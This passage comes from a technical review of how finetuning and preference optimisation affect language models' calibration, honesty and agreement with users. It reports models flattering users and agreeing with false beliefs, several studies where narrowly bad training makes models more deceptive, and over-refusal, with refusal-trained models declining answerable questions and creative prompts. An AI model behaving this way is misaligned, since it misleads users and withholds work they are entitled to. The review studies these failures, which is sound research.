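To discourage guessing, a developer has to change the example answers. The easiest way would be to train the model on its own answers, on the assumption that it will write only what it knows. Becker and colleagues tested this method, called FLAME, and found no improvement. In their main comparison, 34% of the claims in the biographies were supported, against 36% after standard SFT, because the base model's own answers contained falsehoods. Removing claims that the model couldn't consistently recall raised the share to 56% but halved the number of supported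 claims.

### Examples of "I don't know"

Instead of removing unknown facts, developers can keep the questions and replace the answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the dataset in which half the facts were unknown. They reported how many test questions the model answered and how many of those answers were right, from which these figures follow:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
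|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model's right answers fell by about 7 points and its wrong answers by about 35. On an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, its score would rise from −14 to +14. The new labels also prevented most of the damage from long training. After 50 passes through the data, 61.8% of the model's answers were right, the same share as at the best stopping point, and it answered only slightly fewer questions.

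These examples work because a model tends to respond to unfamiliar questions the way its training examples responded to questions that were unfamiliar to it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes this finding in its review of earlier work. A model will produce a confident date if those training responses were confident dates, and it will refuse if they were refusals. A developer who can identify the unfamiliar questions can therefore choose the model's default response to them.

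It is hard to keep the model from also giving that response to questions it could have answered. Becker and colleagues tested their finetuned models on UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones about things that don't exist. In one part of the test, their method raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 51% to 79%. But the published precision figures imply that refusals of answerable questions also rose, from about 24% to 47%. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following. Most of those 30 were requests for creative writing, which required few facts or none.

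A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is only 60% sure of a date never misleads anyone on those questions, but it also withholds an answer that would be right 60% of the time. Developers can't easily reuse "I don't know" examples for another model, because a question that was unfamiliar to one base model may be easy for a larger one. The larger model would then learn to deny knowledge it has, which is the reverse of Gao's mismatch.

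### Training for warmth

The tone of the examples can affect accuracy even when the facts are meant to stay the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style. The rewritten replies were meant to keep their content, but had more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. They used these conversations to finetune five models that had already completed post-training, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. The dataset was small for SFT, at 1,617 conversations according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

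The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on a test of resistance to conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

Some of the additional errors came from agreement with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with about 7 points higher when the user expressed no belief or emotion. When the user expressed sadness but no false belief, the gap was almost 12 points. In the paper's illustration, a sad user asks whether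 the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

This is a move toward seeking approval, but most of the increase in errors was present even when the user had given no opinion to agree with. The gap narrowed to about 5 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

The researchers ruled out several other causes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length hardly changed the result. Most importantly, the researchers finetuned three of the original models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 points above the original model's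 to 13 points below, depending on the model and test condition, so SFT on these conversations didn't cause the harm by itself.

It is less clear whether warmth necessarily has this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warm language often goes with avoiding contradiction, so training a model to produce one also makes the other more likely. The rewriting could also have softened some of the facts in the examples, which would make the problem easier to fix. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) studies a similar question by pairing warm replies with disagreeable users, but it measures resistance to harmful requests rather than accuracy. A direct test would need training examples in which a warm reply clearly tells the user they are wrong.

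### Wrong answers in one subject

Some researchers train models on deliberately wrong answers in one subject to see whether the effects spread. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with none before. This effect, called emergent misalignment, shows that narrow training can change behaviour broadly, though hostile answers aren't necessarily dishonest.

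In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on wrong answers in mathematics, wrong medical advice or insecure code, and compared it with versions trained on correct answers in the same subjects. They tested honesty under pressure with the MASK benchmark. On one part of MASK, the model trained on wrong mathematics scored 34.3 for honesty, and the model trained on correct mathematics scored 56.9. For medicine, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1.

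The effect varied by training data and test. On another part of MASK, where the model is asked for disinformation, training on insecure code halved the honesty score, but training on wrong mathematics didn't lower it. On DeceptionBench, which compares a model's reasoning and final answer with its belief, training on severely wrong medical advice raised the overall deception rate from 22% to 34%. Severely insecure code raised it only from 25% to 27%, about the rate of the original model. Scores in some DeceptionBench categories move in steps of 6.25 points, so those categories appear to have only about 16 examples, and one or two answers can change a result noticeably.

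Small amounts of bad data may be enough to make a model less honest. When Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary instruction dataset at a ratio of 1%, Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model, while Llama's fell by 8%. On DeceptionBench, Qwen's deception rate rose steadily with the share of bad data, from 19% with none to 26% at a ratio of 20%. Llama's deception rate showed no clear trend and was lower with 5% bad data than with none.

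One proposed explanation is that a model infers what sort of speaker it is meant to imitate. Few writers give wrong medical advice but are honest about everything else, so training on bad advice would also make other kinds of dishonesty more likely. The mixed results suggest that this can happen but don't reliably show how often. Training that only made the answers less consistent could also look like an increase in lying. MASK reduces this risk by repeating its neutral questions, but doesn't remove it.

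### When SFT improves calibration

Xie and colleagues found that SFT made Qwen3 4B less overconfident, whereas the checkpoint comparisons suggest that it makes models overconfident. Average ECE across seven tests fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell slightly, from 54% to 53%, so the model hadn't learned more answers. But among questions in the middle of its confidence range, where it was right about 45% of the time, its average confidence dropped from 100% to 46%.

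Xie and colleagues used the ordinary next-token loss, so the loss can't explain the difference. Their starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and its confidence was usually close to 0 or 100%. SFT therefore had a lot of miscalibration to correct, whereas in the Tülu 3 sequence it followed a base model that may have had little.

They also measured confidence differently. For mathematics and trivia, they used the model's yes-or-no judgement of its own answer, and they included examples of this task in the training data. They collected right and wrong answers from the model and trained it to respond "Yes" to the right ones and "No" to the others. In the church example, suppose the model has answered "the 1820s" a hundred times. Sixty of those answers get the label "Yes" and forty get "No". Training uses the same loss that taught the model to state every date flatly. But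 since the model can't tell which answers are right, it now gets the lowest loss by giving "Yes" a probability of 60%, which is how often it is right.

Xie and colleagues also took the answers themselves from the model's own output on these tasks, sampling repeatedly and keeping a response whose final answer matched the key. (They also call this self-distillation, but it is a way of choosing examples, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used a penalty.) Training on its own checked answers raised the model's score on school mathematics from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. The model has to produce an answer before anyone can select it, so this method can't teach it to claim facts it has no access to, though a lucky guess may still be selected.

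For the four multiple-choice tasks, the researchers trained on the ordinary correct labels. The labels come from people who know more than the model, but each is a single choice, with no surrounding sentence to make it sound certain. The loss therefore favours calibrated probabilities, as in pretraining, and the evaluator reads those probabilities directly.

The training objective still mattered, since DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data reduced ECE much less. The result shows that SFT can calibrate a model when its examples contain information about the model's own mistakes and the test resembles the training data, but not that SFT on any set of answers will restore calibration. Xie and colleagues tested the model on new questions from the same seven tasks, so they didn't find out whether it would stay calibrated on an unfamiliar subject.

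### Confidence outside the training subjects

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested this by training ten models to predict their own accuracy. Before answering each multiple-choice question in science, medicine or arithmetic, a model had to estimate the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers kept some topics out of training and also tested each model on the other datasets.

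They added a small set of trainable parameters and a linear probe, and trained these to minimise the squared error of the estimate. This wasn't ordinary SFT, and the modified model could no longer answer questions. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a model can learn about its own accuracy, rather than about the effects of a typical SFT stage.

The training seemed to work very well. The correlation between estimated and actual accuracy averaged 0.73 on the topics left out of training, compared with 0.04 when the researchers had asked the untrained models for a number. (The comparison flatters the training a little, because it also replaced a stated number with a probe.) But the estimates often followed something other than accuracy, which the researchers call output consistency:

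Output consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ maximum possible entropy)

Output consistency is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is right. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one. Its accuracy on the question is 1%, but its output consistency is 0.88.

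On medical questions, the estimates of one model, Qwen3.5 9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It gave high estimates for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the estimates again followed consistency.

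The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The more a test question differed from the training questions, the closer the model's estimate was to the consistency of its answers rather than their accuracy. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned early on to report how concentrated their own answers were, which works in any subject. Later they learned how well they did on particular kinds of question, and this knowledge applied only to similar ones.

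A consistency signal is still useful, because when a competent model strongly favours one answer, that answer is usually right. The signal would flag a guessed birthday, but not a popular misconception that the model learned firmly in pretraining. A low ECE after SFT, like the one Xie and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence that the model can recognise its confident mistakes in other subjects.

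### Choosing answers that fit the model's evidence

SFT has no fixed effect on a model's regard for truth, because the loss rewards a match with the example answers, whatever they are. For a set of 60/40 questions, the loss alone would favour these outputs:

| Training answers | What the model learns to output |
|---|---|
| Dates that the writer looked up and stated flatly | A flat date, with no sign of doubt |
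| "I don't know" | A refusal, even though A is right 60% of the time |
| Whichever date the user suggested | The user's date |
| "Probably the 1820s, I'm about 60% sure" | The better answer, at the right confidence |
| "Yes" or "No" checks of the answer "the 1820s" | "Yes" with a probability of 60% |

The answers that state dates without hedging move the model toward indifference to truth, since it learns to sound equally sure whatever its evidence. Examples that accommodate the user move it toward approval-seeking, and the warmth experiments suggest this can happen even when researchers only meant to change the tone. The last two kinds of answer support truth-tracking because the confidence they express depends on how often the model is right.

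A developer who wants such answers must test the base model's knowledge before writing them. Becker and colleagues needed ten sampled answers for every factual claim, and the developer must repeat the testing for each new base model. If this is impractical, stopping finetuning early avoids much of the harm from unknown facts, because the model learns them last. In either case, the developer should check the model's confidence on subjects that the examples didn't cover, and count refusals of answerable questions separately from errors.

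## Preference optimisation: effects on confidence

The SFT loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the examples. Preference optimisation instead trains the model to produce answers that raters prefer. At the usual settings, a mild preference can turn an even split between two answers into near certainty.

### From comparisons to a reward

To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a score, or reward *r*, and only the difference between two rewards matters:

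P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. Suppose raters prefer a firm answer ("The church dates from the 1820s") to a hedged one ("Probably the 1820s, though some sources give the 1840s") 60% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

In RLHF, the reward model estimates these rewards, and the language model trains to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that entered the stage:

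Objective = average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The divergence is the average of ln (new probability ÷ reference probability) over the model's answers, and β sets the price of moving away. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. With it, each answer has a net value of *r* − β ln (new probability ÷ reference probability). If one answer had a higher net value than another, shifting a little probability toward it would improve the objective, so at the optimum all the net values are equal. Rearranging gives:

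New probability ∝ reference probability × exp(*r* ÷ β)

### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

This formula multiplies the odds of the firm answer over the hedged one by exp(ln 1.5 ÷ β), which is 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table shows the result for a model that was initially equally likely to give either answer.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Firm answers | Hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
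| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, the model almost never gives the hedged answer, although raters preferred it 40% of the time. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence to this effect, which they call preference collapse. They argue it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

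This can happen even when the raters are unbiased. Suppose they look up every church and always choose the correct date. In the 60/40 case, A then wins 60% of the comparisons. Neither the reward model nor the language model can distinguish the exceptions from the other churches, so the reward gap between A and B is again ln 1.5. A model that started with A at 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 58 gives about 86 to 1, so the model is now 99% confident in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

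After preference optimisation, a model that previously sampled answer B four times out of ten nearly always gives answer A, because the objective favours the best guess. This improves the model's accuracy, but its probabilities no longer indicate how good that guess is.

### DPO and the unbounded margin

DPO uses the same formula in reverse. If the optimum multiplies each probability by exp(*r* ÷ β), then the reward must equal β ln (new probability ÷ reference probability), plus a constant that cancels when comparing two answers. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that needs no reward model:

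Loss = −ln σ(β × Δ)

Δ = ln (new ÷ reference probability of the preferred answer) − ln (new ÷ reference probability of the rejected answer)

Here σ(*x*) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), and the margin Δ is how far training has moved the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one.

Huang and colleagues argue that this loss causes overconfidence because no finite margin minimises it. Its slope with respect to the margin Δ is −β × σ(−βΔ), which is negative at every finite margin, so each further step on the same pair widens the margin. They expect the problem to be worst for facts the reference model doesn't know, because it starts out with no strong leaning for or against either answer.

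The slope is never zero, but it shrinks very quickly as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, its size is 0.05 when the margin is zero, 0.0018 when the margin is 40 and about 0.00003 when it is 80. Because the slope always has the same sign, we can tell which way the margin will move, but not how far it will get in a training run of ordinary length.

The argument also concerns one pair with one fixed label. If 60% of the labels for similar pairs favour the firm answer and 40% favour the hedged one, the average loss is lowest at β × Δ = ln 1.5, a finite margin that multiplies the odds by 58, as before. Margins can grow without limit only if the model learns to tell individual pairs apart, for example by memorising them. A wider margin doesn't necessarily mean more confidence in the preferred answer, because the rejected answer may just have become less likely.

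### How far the margins grew

Huang and colleagues tested the argument by running DPO on an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with 3,000 preference pairs. They measured a different margin, the gap between the model's scores for its two most likely first tokens on factual questions. A gap of 3.61 makes the first token about 37 times as likely as the second. These are the results after one pass through the data, with confident errors again meaning wrong answers at 95% token confidence or more, out of 22,267 questions:

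| | First-token gap | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.61 | 1,615 | 0.357 |
| β = 0.2 | 3.79 | 1,595 | 0.370 |
| β = 0.1 | 3.90 | 1,630 | 0.377 |
| β = 0.05 | 4.07 | 1,701 | 0.389 |

A lower β made the model more confident, as the formula predicts, but only slightly. At the optimum, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the multiplier for a 60% preference from 7.6 to 3,325. One pass through 3,000 pairs evidently left the model far from that optimum.

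With β = 0.1 and ten passes, the gap grew to 4.51, a ratio of about 91 to 1. Confident errors peaked at 2,409 after the eighth pass, 49% more than before DPO, and accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.9% by the tenth. Capping the margin in the loss prevented most of this, which is good evidence that growing margins cause harm when training repeats the same pairs many times. The evidence is weaker for a single pass, which added only 15 confident errors.

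Two other results fit the argument poorly. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth, and the cap made little difference to it. Huang and colleagues link this to the model's high initial entropy, but their theorem predicts the strongest growth where the reference model is most uncertain. When they repeated the Mistral experiment with conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the largest margin on the training pairs was 9, down from 37, but the model made 1,718 confident errors, up from 1,630. The content of the pairs must therefore matter as well as the size of the margin.

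### Before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots accuracy against token confidence on a subset of multiple-choice MMLU questions. The pretrained model's points lie close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, while the post-trained model's points are clearly off it. A loss of knowledge can't explain the difference, because GPT-4's average exam score was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. But the plots compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

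*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B and several post-trained versions of it. The checkpoint comparisons for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are better evidence about this stage, since they show token confidence becoming less reliable between SFT and DPO.

There is little public evidence about the calibration of the largest current models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed developers' reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The developers gave results on dozens of tests for every family, but did not report calibration for any of them.

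### Stated confidence

A user who can't see token probabilities can ask the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that this often worked better than estimating the model's probabilities. They tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and estimated the probability of an answer from agreement among ten samples, because most of the developers didn't provide token probabilities. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for agreement. Both methods did poorly on TruthfulQA, with ECEs of 0.350 and 0.445 respectively. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the error of stated confidence there to 0.198.

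Better-calibrated confidence wasn't always more informative. For Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had less than half the ECE of sampling agreement but a worse Brier score (0.186 compared with 0.156, after adjusting the scale of both). Tian and colleagues measured stated confidence only in finished models, so their results don't show how much RLHF had already damaged it.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that express confidence. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line to each answer giving a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even if raters had rejected that answer. When the better answer had low confidence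 and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models chose the worse one much more often than they did without the scores.

They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The effects on calibration were mixed, although the paper says that PPO worsened it. For Llama, the ECE of stated confidence fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with written reasoning, for example, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Adding the error to the accuracy suggests that the model's average stated confidence rose from about 98% to nearly 100%. ECE improved because the model got better at mathematics, despite this slight rise in confidence.

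The damage was clearer when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score and the ordinary reward model scored the whole reply. These are Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, without written reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |

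In the last row, the model states almost 100% confidence whatever the question, so its stated confidence is almost useless for telling which answers are right. This suggests why stated confidence can sometimes remain more reliable than the model's probabilities. Preference optimisation acts on the probability of every answer, but it acts directly on a stated number only if the training replies contain one. The extra prompts may have had other effects, since they also lowered the models' scores in ordinary conversation.

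### Distorted scale and lost information

When training makes a model overconfident, the model may still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A developer can then restore calibration by rescaling its confidence values, without retraining the model. Otherwise, rescaling can at best replace every confidence value with the model's average accuracy.

The formula for the optimum shows when each of these happens. If the raters check every date and the model was calibrated before this stage, preference optimisation at β = 0.1 raises the model's odds to the eleventh power, with one factor from the reference model and ten from the reward. A confidence of 55% becomes 90%, 60% becomes 99%, and 75% becomes 99.999%. The answers keep the same order of confidence, and taking the eleventh root of the new odds recovers the original values exactly. Temperature scaling, the usual rescaling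 method, makes this correction with a single exponent, which the developer fits on questions with known answers.

A preference for firm wording is harder to undo because it affects what the user reads. Suppose a model used to answer firmly 80% of the time when its evidence was strong and 20% of the time when it was weak. If raters prefer the firm version 60% of the time in both cases, these rates become 99.6% and 93.5%. A firm answer used to be four times as likely with strong evidence as with weak, and is now only 1.07 times as likely, so a user who sees one reply can tell little about the evidence from its tone. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can still distinguish strong evidence from weak.

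Rescaling cannot correct a model's confidence when raters prefer some answers for reasons unrelated to their truth. Suppose a model is rightly 60% sure of a church's date and 90% sure of a bridge's. Raters choose the church answer 70% of the time because they like how it sounds, but have no preference about the bridge answer. The model's confidence in the church date rises above 99.9%, while its confidence in the bridge date stays at 90%. The order of the two values is now wrong, so no rescaling that preserves it can correct them. The developer would need to know which answers had benefited from their style.

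Xie and colleagues tested DPO in a setting where style played little part. They trained Qwen3 4B on the same data as in their SFT experiment, with β = 0.05. The preferred response was correct, and the rejected response was a wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia answers, an empty string. The pairs also included the model's "Yes" or "No" judgements of its own answers, with the correct judgement preferred. The table sorts the model's TriviaQA answers into tenths by confidence and shows some of the groups.

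| Tenth, from least confident | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Accuracy after DPO | Confidence after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 24% | 23% | 18% | 0% |
| Fourth | 34% | 98% | 27% | 0% |
| Fifth | 45% | 100% | 42% | 29% |
| Sixth | 59% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Seventh | 74% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Tenth | 94% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

After DPO, confidence jumped from near 0 to 100% at about the point where "Yes" became the better guess. This matches the formula, which at β = 0.05 gives near certainty even for a 60% chance of being right. Before DPO, the jump came too early, when only about a third of the answers were right. DPO therefore improved the yes-or-no decision and reduced ECE on this test from 0.255 to 0.172, but the probabilities remained extreme.

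Confidence also became less informative in the top tenths after DPO. Before DPO, confidence rounded to 100% in both the seventh and the last tenth, but accuracy rose from 74% to 94% between them. Tiny differences in probability therefore still separated better answers from worse ones, and rescaling could have used them. After DPO, accuracy was between 87% and 90% in all four top tenths.

Across all seven tests, AUROC fell only from 0.81 to 0.79, and on two of them it rose noticeably. The largest fall was on school mathematics, from 0.77 to 0.63. Part of the loss may come from the measurement. Xie and colleagues counted "Yes" or "No" as having zero probability if it wasn't among the 20 most likely tokens, which would give many answers exactly the same confidence. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the pairs didn't come from human raters, so the result applies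 to the DPO loss more than to a typical preference stage.

Rescaling can also help less when a confidence measure is coarse. When Tian and colleagues applied temperature scaling to GPT-4 on the science questions of SciQ, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.201 to 0.084, but the ECE of sampling agreement fell only from 0.219 to 0.165. One likely reason is that when all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is exactly 100%, which temperature scaling cannot change.

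Huang and colleagues found that DPO made the entropy of a model's output less useful for separating right from wrong answers among those with at least 95% confidence, which users would be most inclined to trust. AUROC for these answers fell from 0.69 to 0.62, though the comparison isn't exact because DPO also changes which answers reach 95%. To check whether rescaling is enough, a developer can compare AUROC before and after preference optimisation on the same questions, using the full token probabilities. If AUROC has held steady while ECE has risen, the scale is probably at fault. If AUROC has fallen, the model needs further training or an outside check on its answers.

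## Preference optimisation: effects on honesty and agreement with the user

Preference optimisation trains a model to produce more of what raters prefer, even when they can't tell which reply is correct. Suppose a user guesses that a village church dates from the 1840s. One reply warmly confirms the guess, and another explains that most sources give the 1820s. A rater usually has no records to check the date against. If they can't tell which date is right, they choose based on what they can see, such as the tone, the amount of detail and whether the reply agrees with the user.

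### What raters reward when they can't check the facts

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same data.

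A reply's agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors that raters would prefer it. But raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

In a second experiment, each of 266 prompts had a user state a misconception and ask for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 chose a persuasive reply that agreed with the user over a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, showed the same pattern and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, so a typical model's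 agreeing replies would be chosen less often.

Users are often right, so agreement isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They graded replies on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then compared the preferred reply with the rejected one in three datasets.

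| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the preference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on replies to their own questions. The datasets differed much more on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with these by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured disagreement.

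Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But a weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on the model. The more agreeable reply won 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, excluding ties. If agreeableness alone had caused those wins, preference optimisation at β = 0.1 would turn an even split into about 97% agreeable replies if training reached the optimum. The real effect should be smaller, because agreeable replies also win for other reasons and training usually stops well short of the optimum. The study examined the labels without training a model on them, so it did not measure the actual effect.

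### How optimisation amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a reward model will make a language model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Light optimisation makes agreement more common if the agreeing replies have a higher average reward than the correcting ones, and less common if they have a lower one.

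The size of the change also depends on how often the model already agreed with users' false beliefs after earlier training stages. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 0.2 more than every correcting one, and β is 0.1. The odds of agreement then rise about sevenfold. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time would do so 65% of the time, while one that started at 1% would reach only 7%.

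Under heavy optimisation, the average reward no longer reliably predicts whether agreement will become more common. A few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase agreement even if most agreeing replies score badly.

To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several replies from an SFT model. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. This is good evidence that the difference in reward causes the change in sycophancy, especially since they had measured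 that difference on replies from another model.

Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed effects in practice. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

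One reason raters may favour agreement is that they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. The large preference in Chatbot Arena for agreement with invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, though the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions to raters.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric emphasising the value and another with a rubric emphasising its opposite.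 After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to emphasise the opposites. They agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing. However, the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

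### Are base models already sycophantic?

If base models already agree with users, preference optimisation can't be the only source of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether they do in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), using prompts in which a user described their own views and then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or AI research. According to Yao and colleagues, large pretrained models already tended to choose the user's view, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency.

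A later test put the same questions about AI research to OpenAI's models and got a very different result. The base models chose the user's view between 48% and 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two later instruction-tuned models did so more than 90% of the time. One had been trained with reinforcement learning, but the other had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), partly on outputs that raters had scored highly. Raters' approval can therefore affect a model through SFT as well.

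One possible explanation is that Anthropic's starting model wasn't a pure base model. The company's published procedure began by training the model to behave as if it had just read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, but it isn't clear whether the model Perez and colleagues tested had gone through this step.

Yao and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers have been measuring two behaviours under one name. The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model they tested moved toward such claims, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Part of this effect was priming, since just mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half as much effect as the professor's statement.

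The second behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. The researchers let each model answer, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base did. Even among the fifth of answers they held most firmly, released models gave up between 6% and 52%.

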